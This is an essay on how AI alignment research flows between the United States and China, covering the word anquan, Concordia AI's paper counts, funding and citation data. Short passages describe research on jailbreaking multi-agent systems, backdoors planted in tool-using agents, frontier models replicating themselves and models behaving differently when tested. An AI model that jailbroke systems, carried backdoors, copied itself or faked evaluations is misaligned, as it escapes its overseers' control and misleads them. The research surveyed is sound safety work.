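# Reciprocity in Alignment Research between the United States and China

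## What would it mean for alignment knowledge to flow both ways?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Universities and companies in the United States and China publish such work, much of it in English and free to read. But the two governments are rivals in AI, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the result as a good deal of exchange between academics, some between firms and much less between governments. Whether safety knowledge flows both ways depends partly on what counts as safety knowledge and partly on what one would accept in return.

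### Alignment and frontier AI safety

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey from a Peking University group, says the field aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The difficulty is older than computers, and *Positive AI* (2023) notes that economists and lawyers have long studied it as the principal–agent problem, in which a person acting for someone else may not do what the other person wants.

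The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. The Peking University survey classes such training as "forward alignment". It uses "backward alignment" for gathering evidence on whether the training succeeded and governing the system accordingly.

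Frontier AI safety is a wider field than alignment. It covers severe risks from the most capable models, including loss of human control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, classes weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. A typical example of frontier safety work is testing, before release, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out. Alignment alone does not cover this risk, because a perfectly obedient model would help whoever asked.

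### Anquan, and what a Chinese "AI safety" paper is about

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Roughly, English-speaking engineers use "safety" for protection against harm that a system does to its surroundings, and "security" for protection against harm that attackers do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, complains that Chinese paper titles, keywords and standards indexes cannot record this difference, and proposes that engineers write *anbao* (安保) for security. The proposal would help with cybersecurity, but it doesn't address another sense of *anquan* in official texts, control over what a system may say.

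That sense is easiest to see in the national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET's translator chose "safety". An appendix lists 31 risks under five headings. The first is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes incitement to subvert state power, separatism, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights (such as privacy) and unreliable output in sensitive services such as medicine. No entry mentions loss of human control or help with weapons. The standard calls for developers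 to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks.

Much of this list would look ordinary in any country. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes that the standard's 2024 predecessor addressed internationally recognised concerns (bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement) but also set rules, peculiar to China's censored internet, on how to answer questions about the country's political system and history.

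Researchers then build tests to match the rules. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) evaluates the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with a test set organized under the same five headings, starting with core socialist values. *ChineseSafe* (2024) contains 205,034 examples collected to fit Chinese rules on internet content. One example, filed under illegal activities and "political sensitivity", is a question about whether the persistence of corrupt conduct among officials implies that corruption is hard to root out. An American reader would probably expect something else from a "safety benchmark".

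Observers disagree about how much this should affect assessments of Chinese safety work as a whole. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that political security comes first in the Chinese concept and that Western analysts have mistaken shared vocabulary for shared concerns. He notes that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard. Two of the analysts he has in mind, Sheehan and Singer, accept in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules. But they stress that a non-binding official framework of September 2025 discusses weapons misuse and loss of human control at some length. These positions are closer than they sound, since Colville relies mainly on what the state enforces, and Sheehan and Singer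 on what its advisers have begun to worry about. Both imply that a count of safety papers cannot rely much on the word *anquan* in titles.

Counts of safety research therefore depend on definitions. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes AI safety and international exchange on it, counted papers on large models and on AI for science. It left out work on smaller models, though it acknowledged that much of this was relevant to safety, as well as work on the security of model weights and on autonomous weapons. Its notable papers still include mixed cases, such as a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests ordinary harmlessness together with "Chinese values, such as harmony". Nationality is also hard to assign. One of the listed research groups belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the researchers who did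 its safety work were based in the United States.

English has a milder version of the same problem. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) finds at least three senses of "AI safety" in the research literature: harmful content, resistance to users who try to trick a model into producing it, and the behavior of models that use software tools. It warns that someone who sees a good dataset of the last kind in one language may wrongly conclude that harmful content in that language has been tested too.

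### How knowledge can travel

Knowledge about safety can pass between the two countries by several routes.

- Papers, most of which researchers post as free preprints.
- Datasets and code, which let another group repeat or extend a method without rebuilding it.
- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study. Meta's Llama is an American example and Alibaba's Qwen a Chinese one.
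- Company reports on how developers tested a model and what rules they set themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.
- People: students, employees and co-authors, who carry know-how that papers leave out. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI.
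- Joint statements by scientists. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, were the lead writers for a steering committee that included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Some statements come out of Track 2 dialogues, regular meetings of scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments.
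- Government talks. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, reported the launch of another in May 2026, and in October, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, was discussing what would come next.

These routes involve very different amounts of joint effort, and Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal and then work separately, while in collaboration they do the work together. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which 27 countries and the European Union signed. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They use "cooperation" for both and acknowledge that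 scholars have not agreed on any of these terms. A joint statement by American and Chinese scientists is on its face coordination, while a paper they write together is collaboration.

Much of the alignment knowledge that passes between the two countries does so without any agreement or joint work, as when an engineer in Hangzhou reads a Californian preprint and copies the method. Bucknall and colleagues treat one country's unilateral sharing of a technology as a form of cooperation, though this fits awkwardly with their own definitions.

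### Production, uptake and gain

People who ask whether the exchange is mutual are often asking three things at once: whether each side produces research, whether the other side uses it, and whether each gains equally. Each question needs a different kind of evidence. Publication counts are evidence of production. Use, or uptake, means that other researchers or developers take up a finding, method, dataset or model, and evidence of it can be found in citations, borrowed code and the technical reports of new models. Gain is the hardest to establish because it requires judging how the user would have fared without the borrowed work.

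One paper, *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can support three different answers to this question. A team at Minzu University of China in Beijing tried to make a language model consistent in its values on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They started from a Chinese-language extension of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on about 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites and regulations. They then had one model write provocative questions, a second answer them and a third filter the answers, which yielded 64,238 training examples. To make the questioner provocative enough, they trained it on the bad answers in Safe RLHF, a dataset that other researchers had built to make models safer. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 5 by how well they matched mainstream Chinese ideology, with 3 for a neutral answer. On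 the Chinese questions, the finished model averaged 4.80, compared with 2.86 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The paper counts toward China's production of alignment research, even under the strict definition, because the model pursues its developers' goals more reliably than before and the definition applies whatever those goals are. It is also clear evidence of uptake from the United States to China, since the work builds on an American open-weight model. Uptake in the other direction is possible because the team released its dataset publicly, but the release is not evidence that anyone has used it. The paper mostly benefits developers who want a model that keeps to official positions. An American laboratory worried about loss of control might learn something from the three-model training procedure, which would work for other values as well, but little from the rest.

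Knowledge can also flow one way and still benefit both sides. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Whether alignment research is similar enough to those locks for the comparison to hold is contested, partly because some safety methods, including RLHF, also make a model more capable in general.

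### Two kinds of reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane supplied the standard vocabulary for judging such exchanges. He started from the fact that states have no common government to enforce their bargains, so cooperation has to rest on something else, and reciprocity is the obvious candidate. In the abstract of his 1986 article in International Organization, he distinguishes two kinds. Specific reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when one country cuts a tariff on condition that another cuts one worth about as much. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, the partners may be a group rather than particular countries, and norms of obligation matter more. A contributor to a common stock, for example, expects the stock to be kept up but not each item to be repaid.

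The notes to Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) trace the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity to the sociologist Peter Blau. He contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits exactly and need no trust, with social exchange, where obligations are vaguer and follow one another over time. The notes add that under diffuse reciprocity, a member's cooperation depends more on whether the group as a whole keeps functioning than on how any one partner behaves. Keohane thought both kinds had weaknesses. Partners in a specific exchange can quarrel endlessly over whether two items are equal, and members who share a common stock may be tempted to draw on it without adding to it.

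Open publication is a poor fit for specific reciprocity, because a researcher who posts a paper on a public server cannot choose its readers by country. Even if the server blocked Chinese addresses, a colleague in Singapore could forward the file. A reader in Shanghai also leaves no less of the paper for a reader in Chicago. The author can publish to everyone or withhold the work from everyone, including American universities and rival American companies. Private circulation among named partners is possible, but then the work is not published. The same holds for datasets, code and model weights once they are online. Visas, joint tests and government briefings are different. A host can grant or refuse them partner by partner, so a condition of equal return could have some force there. Publishing safety research for everyone, including rivals, whether or not they publish in return, is called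 unilateral openness.

However, free access does not guarantee that foreign researchers can read a document. The Chinese text of the generative AI standard went online on June 30, 2025, and CSET's translation is dated May 28, 2026, eleven months later. Zhao's article on *anquan* included a full English version for foreign readers, which Chinese standards and policy documents usually lack. American researchers who do not read Chinese can easily follow China's English-language papers, but they depend on a small number of translators for much of the rest.

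## How much alignment research does China publish, and who does it?

Journalists and analysts usually take their figures for Chinese safety research from a database kept by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, which reports the totals in successive editions of a survey. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gave an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The 2025 edition gave a rise from 11 to 26 a month. The 2026 edition, published on July 14, 2026, counted 57 papers in April 2026, up nearly 60 percent from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

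These figures do not form a single series because the two older editions give averages over many months, while the 2026 figures are for single months, which can fluctuate as researchers rush to meet conference deadlines. Where the editions can be compared, they agree fairly well. The 2024 edition's two averages come to about 10 papers a month over thirteen months, close to the 11 from which the 2025 edition starts. But the count for June 2025 was already well above the 2025 edition's average of 26, so comparing 57 with 26 makes growth look faster than it was.

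In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded after two weeks in China in July 2026, Nathan Labenz describes a more than tenfold rise, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60. He took his numbers from Concordia's website, so they do not independently confirm Concordia's count. Concordia's own average for mid-2023 was 6 papers a month, which makes the rise a little under tenfold.

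### What the count includes

To be included in the 2024 edition, a paper needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and had to study a frontier model. Concordia gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models and GPT-3 as one that fell short. If Concordia has kept that threshold, some of the growth would be ordinary safety work that qualifies because, by 2026, almost anyone who experiments on a language model uses one stronger than GPT-3.5. Chinese research on large models of every kind surely also grew over the same years, so more safety papers need not mean that safety makes up a larger share of that research.

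Concordia's total covers more than alignment research. The organization sorts papers under headings adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. "Alignment" covers work on controlling what a system tends to do, and "robustness" covers resistance to attacks and disturbances. "Systemic safety" covers broader risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. "Monitoring" includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A paper on watermarking machine-written text therefore counts as much toward the total as a paper on deceptive models. In 2024 alignment was the largest heading. Some of the monitoring papers would also count as alignment research, since they try to detect when a model does not do what its developers intend, but the number of Chinese alignment papers must still be well below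 the headline figure.

"Chinese" is a loose label here too, since one of the groups in the 2024 edition is Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

Concordia also has an interest in the field it measures. It argues for cooperation, which gives it a reason to want Chinese safety work to look substantial. It wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authors roughly one in ten of the papers in the database. It also holds a safety forum at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai and runs its own platform for testing models. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who wrote the 2026 edition with two others, said the discussions covered Chinese research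 and the possibility of coordinating a slowdown in AI development.

There is no sign that Concordia's interest has led it to pad the numbers. It publishes its list of papers, so readers can check the entries. It also publishes results that reflect badly on Chinese developers. Labenz cites its testing platform when he says that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia's interest is more likely to affect borderline cases, where someone has to decide whether a paper is about safety.

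Concordia's database covers only Chinese work, so it offers no American count to compare with the 57. For a rough comparison, Labenz asked Claude and another chatbot how many AI safety papers appear each month in the United States or the English-speaking world. Their guesses ranged from 50 to a few hundred, and he concluded that American output is some multiple of China's but less than ten times as large. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion, since at its low end the two countries are about level. Even a careful count of papers would tend to understate American work, much of which comes from companies and nonprofits that also publish blog posts, model reports and software. Chinese safety researchers work mostly in universities, where the usual product is a paper.

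### The main research groups

The 2026 edition lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. The 2024 edition listed 11, and the one before it 13. The drop in 2024 came from a stricter rule. Concordia included a group only if one of its members was among the last two or three names, where senior researchers usually appear, on at least three papers. It dropped five groups, added four, and merged two Tsinghua teams into one. If the threshold is still three papers, the list will grow as groups publish faster, so the increase from 11 to 28 need not mean that 17 new teams have started work.

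Concordia also tried to judge quality, and found that 8 of the 11 groups in 2024 had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked among the top 2 percent of scientists in their field by citations. It called these measures incomplete and lagging. They show that able people have taken up the subject, but most of the honours reward a whole career and are weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers.

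Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, is the largest single producer of alignment research in China. Its SALAD-Bench tests models with more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Its researchers have also rewritten ordinary requests as programming tasks to see whether a model that refuses a harmful request in plain language will also refuse it in code. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an older survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, also credits the laboratory with OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. Safety is only part of the laboratory's work, and it also trains its own family of general models, InternLM.

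Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in a 2024 speech that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". Labenz found this idea central to Chinese discussions of safety, and found that few people there disputed that safety in Chinese models still lags behind capability. Zhou's second job gives his laboratory unusual influence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he chairs the new working group on AI safety in TC260, the national committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for work on frontier risks before they arise and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

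Several teams at Tsinghua University publish alignment research. Huang Minlie leads one that works on conversational AI and large models. Another, which specialises in statistical machine learning, worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The same team also built an attack in which chatbots play different roles to jailbreak a system of several AI agents. A third group at the university argued that aligning an agent with a person's intentions is not enough, because the agent must also cope with a changing environment and stay within limits on its time and money.

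Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University has worked on how AI affects society and on using weaker models to correct the answers of stronger ones. Other Peking University researchers, with colleagues at WeChat AI, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. They had substantial success planting backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools. Fudan University's language-processing group has published on watermarks, making trained models forget dangerous material, and the risks of models using outside tools.

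Smaller groups studied some subjects that Americans tend to associate with their own safety community. Researchers at Tianjin University built OpenEval, which includes tests of power-seeking, "self-awareness" and cooperation with other AI systems. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote a set of hostile test questions about the misuse of AI in chemistry.

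### Strong and thin topics

In the 2024 edition, Chinese research was strong in alignment and robustness but had few papers on interpretability. Alignment work had already moved from improving RLHF to multi-agent systems and removing knowledge from trained models. Evaluations were shifting from tests for toxic language, bias and forbidden content toward tests for power-seeking and help with weapons. The interpretability count was low partly because, as Concordia noted, much of that research uses models too small to enter the database. The gap was therefore smaller than it appeared from the count, and any later growth may partly reflect interpretability researchers moving to bigger models.

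Concordia AI's newsletter gives some idea of later research. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) highlighted papers on superalignment, the problem of controlling systems more capable than the people who supervise them. *AI Safety in China #23* mentioned work on safe protein-design models and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. A 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, selected technical papers on agent security, AI for science and mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to particular internal components.

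On his podcast, Labenz listed several papers that support this. A December 2024 paper claimed that frontier systems could already replicate themselves. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examined models that behave differently when they appear to know they are being tested. Two papers on robots followed. The first showed how disturbed inputs cause failures in the models that control robots, and the second, six months later, described training the models to withstand such disturbances. Two interpretability papers appeared in March 2026 alone. At an event around the World AI Conference, Labenz also saw a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to separate components of a model, which the developer could then switch off. The approach closely resembled work that the American firm AE Studio had done with Anthropic.

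Labenz chose these titles to show how familiar Chinese research would look to an American listener, so they are a poor guide to how common each topic is in that research. They do show that Chinese researchers now work on interpretability and deception. Judging how much of this work came from reading American papers would require examining citations and borrowed methods.

Chinese academics publish on loss of control, but official bodies treat it as less pressing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. Labenz had the impression that Chinese safety research is less speculative and focuses more on reliability and protecting minors. He asked a professor who had published a lot on safety whether colleagues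 shared estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, as people do in San Francisco. The professor said no and seemed surprised that Americans did.

He also asked several times whether anyone was trying to align a model with a Chinese philosophical tradition such as Confucianism, and found nobody. One professor told him that people of his own generation were all engineers and knew little of the classics. The Minzu University project shows that Chinese researchers do align models with values specific to China, but it used the state's values.

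### CnAISDA and the state

In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is less of an organization than its name suggests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the Chinese name says "network", not "association", and that the official address and phone number are at Tsinghua. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its members. The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which opened in September 2024, was not on the list,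 despite its name.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA served mainly to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. They saw no sign, as of June 2025, that it could test frontier models itself. They judged its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government. Those leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

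Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, both evaluate AI systems. An American counterpart that wanted a joint test would probably have to arrange it with one of these institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. It finds a similar problem in Washington, where several agencies are involved in evaluating models and none is clearly in charge.

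### Who pays

Chinese researchers now publish too much safety work to be dismissed out of hand, as they were in some early discussion on English-language forums. That dismissal was harsh but understandable when Concordia was finding six papers a month. The dispute is now over whether people outside a university or state laboratory can make a living from the subject. In *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (ChinaTalk, October 5, 2026), Nick Corvino argues that they mostly cannot. Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had few options beyond poorly funded doctoral study and a handful of jobs. He thinks the main obstacle is money, and that indifference to the risks matters less.

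Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and he expects well over $1 billion by 2027 as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and enrich potential donors. Independent safety work in China, he writes, has "basically no money", though this is a judgement from experience rather than a numerical estimate. As EconoTimes notes, the available donation figures do not show what independent groups receive. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, about a tenth of all donations, but nobody has separated out AI safety. Philanthropy is only part of total funding, since Chinese universities pay safety researchers' salaries and American AI companies pay for large safety teams.

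Still, Corvino's account of why private money is scarce is persuasive. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies supplied 77 percent of the Chinese total and individuals 22 percent, whereas individuals supplied 67 percent of the American total. Many American safety organisations began when a few people with an unusual idea persuaded one rich donor to back them. Companies that give mainly to health and education are unlikely to back such ideas. China's 2016 Charity Law also places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

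Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also of 2016, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the process. Money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino cites the researcher Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80 to 90 percent of their funds abroad to raising that share at home in the years after the law. An American foundation that wanted more Chinese alignment research, perhaps because Americans could read the results for free, would have trouble funding it.

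The state pays for most of the large institutions. Besides Shanghai AI Laboratory, Corvino lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and TC260, and says none of them works primarily on safety. The Beijing Academy, for instance, also trains general models, so its safety researchers compete with that work for resources. He says CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own. He argues that this arrangement favours questions the state already considers important, whereas an American nonprofit can spend years on a question that neither the US government nor any company considers important yet.

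Commercial firms provide another source of income, though mostly for a different kind of work. A company that wants to launch an AI product to the Chinese public must get onto a government list, which has more than 6,000 entries. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who offer to handle the paperwork and more formal firms that sell safety testing. Their customers are paying to get a product approved, which may lead to better filters and test sets but gives little reason to study whether a model would deceive its developers.

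The new safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI may be an exception to Corvino's account. Labenz attended the opening in July 2026, where people told him its funding came from neither the government nor the university. He took it to be philanthropic but never learned the source. One of the five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing. The organisers want to host foreign researchers and send their own students to safety centres abroad, and they named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the event.

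## Who cites whom, and who writes papers together?

Citations and joint papers are the usual evidence of whether Americans read Chinese papers, since authors are expected to name the work they draw on and the people they worked with. The number of Chinese papers doesn't show this. Citation and co-authorship data exist for AI as a whole and for AI safety defined very broadly. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often American and Chinese alignment researchers cite each other, so any answer for alignment has to be inferred from these wider fields.

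### Shares of papers and citations

The most useful source is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, which trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a large database of publications. Its statistics page, *AI safety*, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 11,829 (21 percent) had at least one author from an American organisation, and 6,772 (12 percent) had at least one from a Chinese organisation. Germany came third with 5 percent. A joint American and Chinese article counts for both countries.

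China's annual output rose by 365 percent over the period and America's by 66 percent. If both had grown at a steady rate, the United States would have published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. Growth was probably not that smooth, but the two countries were clearly closer in output by the end than in their six-year totals.

ETO's definition is far wider than alignment research, covering safety, security and related concerns, and ETO warns that its model sometimes selects irrelevant articles. China's total averages about 94 articles a month, well above the 57 that Concordia AI counted in April 2026, so many of these articles must fall outside Concordia's focus on frontier models.

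ETO's releases are not comparable with each other either. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, American authors contributed to 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The count for 2019 to 2024 is lower, at 11,829, even though that period replaces 2018 with 2024, which almost certainly had more American articles. ETO must have changed its database or its model between the releases, so the drop from 30 to 21 percent is poor evidence of an American decline.

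American safety articles have received 48.1 citations on average and Chinese ones 35.5, but the Chinese articles are newer and have had less time to collect citations. ETO's "top-cited" measure adjusts for age by taking the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. A second table on the statistics page appears to cover this group. It includes 1,643 American and 916 Chinese articles, which are 13.9 percent of all American safety articles and 13.5 percent of all Chinese ones, so articles from the two countries were about equally likely to become highly cited.

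China's position is weaker in safety than in AI generally. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives American authors 36 percent of top-cited AI articles and Chinese authors 31 percent. For top-cited safety articles, the shares are 30 and 16 percent. The main reason seems to be that Chinese researchers write fewer safety articles, since those they write do about as well as American ones. Tsinghua University has the most top-cited articles of any organisation, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations per article.

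However, these figures do not show where the citations came from. A citation from Shanghai counts as much as one from Stanford toward placing a Chinese article in the top tenth.

### Home bias

Researchers in most countries cite their compatriots more than expected for the size of their country, a tendency known as home bias. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured it across 20 fields of science and engineering, using 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals and about 202 million citations to them. Chinese articles received 57.2 percent of their citations from authors in China, and American articles received 37.1 percent of theirs from authors in the United States.

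Part of this is simply size, because a country with many scientists supplies many of the world's citations. The three economists therefore subtracted each country's share of the world's publications:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − country's share of world publications

Home bias was 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. Working backwards, China had about 15 percent of publications in their data and the United States about 21 percent. India and Iran came after China, at 23.2 points each. China's home bias was 28.5 points in 2000 and has risen steadily since. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, and it remained about as large when the economists allowed for distance and language.

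They did not establish the cause, but they suggest that Chinese scientists may feel pressure to cite colleagues and senior figures who influence grants and promotions. In support, they found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from articles on the same topic as the cited article. When they discounted the excess home citations, China fell from second to fourth in the world ranking, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

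Home bias may also explain some of the high citation counts of Chinese safety articles. But *Paper tiger?* does not measure alignment, and its sample of journal articles misses the preprints and conference papers where most alignment research appears. Home bias may also be weaker in alignment, because much of the founding work on methods such as RLHF came from outside China and Chinese authors could hardly avoid citing it.

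A high home bias in China also doesn't tell us whether Americans neglect Chinese work. *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025), by the same economists, tests this in chemistry, a field in which China is unusually strong. The study covers 751 leading chemists outside the United States, 156 of them at Chinese institutions. It pairs each article from a Chinese laboratory with articles from other countries that were of similar quality, as far as observable measures allowed. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States were 28 percent less likely to cite the Chinese article.

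This discount was only half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. Chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China did not face a similar discount, which is evidence against ethnic prejudice as the explanation. No other leading chemistry country had a discount, and Germany and Switzerland had a small premium. Writing for the London School of Economics, the economists speculated that frequent retraction scandals have led foreign scientists to trust Chinese results less. The effect of American training suggests that personal acquaintance also matters.

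### A ratio that allows for size

The same adjustment for size can be made in each direction separately. For American citations of Chinese work, the ratio is the share of American citations that go to Chinese papers divided by China's share of all papers. A ratio of 1 means that Americans cite Chinese work in proportion to its volume.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world publishes 1,000 safety papers, of which 500 are American, 200 are Chinese and 300 are from elsewhere. Each cites 20 other safety papers.

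| Invented example | Americans citing Chinese papers | Chinese citing American papers |
|---|---|---|
| All citations given | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Citations to the other country | 800 | 1,800 |
| Share of citations given | 8% | 45% |
| Other country's share of papers | 20% | 50% |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Citations per paper cited | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Chinese authors in this example cite American work almost as often as its volume predicts, while Americans cite Chinese work less than half as often. The counts in the bottom row hide this. Each Chinese paper receives 4 citations from Americans and each American paper receives 3.6 from Chinese authors, so Americans look slightly more attentive, but only because there are more of them.

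Raw counts can also suggest a change in citation habits when there is none. If Chinese groups doubled their output to 400 papers and the American ratio stayed at 0.4, American citations to Chinese work would rise from 800 to about 1,333. This two-thirds increase could look like growing American attention to Chinese safety research, even though Americans had become no more inclined to cite it.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) makes a related calculation for AI as a whole, using nearly two million papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the links between countries with those in randomised networks, in which each country kept roughly its actual number of links. Citations between the United States and China increased from 2000 to 2021 but fell further and further below the number expected at random. The paper adds citations in both directions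 together, so the shortfall could come from Americans citing Chinese work less than expected, from the reverse, or from both.

Counting citations between American and Chinese alignment papers would not be a large project. Concordia's published list of Chinese safety papers could serve as half of the sample. The other half would be an American list compiled under the same rule. The alignment papers in both lists would then have to be marked, and the citations in each direction counted by year. Papers with authors in both countries would need to be counted separately, and self-citations should be excluded. American citations to British or Canadian papers would be a better baseline than a ratio of 1, because researchers tend to favor papers from their own country, which pushes most foreign ratios below 1.

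Even a careful count would miss some citations between the two countries. Databases are slow to record new preprints and often lack their authors' affiliations. They also tend to miss American companies' blog posts and model reports, so Chinese use of that work would look smaller than it is. Citations are also only a rough sign of use. An author may list a paper among twenty others in an introduction without having used it, and an engineer may copy a method into a product without citing anything. Reading a sample of the citing passages would help with the first problem but not the second.

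### Joint papers

A joint paper is stronger evidence of exchange than a citation, because the authors have usually discussed the work with each other. Bucknall and colleagues used ETO data to chart the foreign co-authors of American safety papers. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and has remained so, but a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the chart ends just as research on aligning large language models begins to grow quickly.

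The pattern is similar for AI in general. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), also using ETO data, reports that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. But Gallo and colleagues found that the two countries collaborate less than expected, and that the shortfall has grown since 2000.

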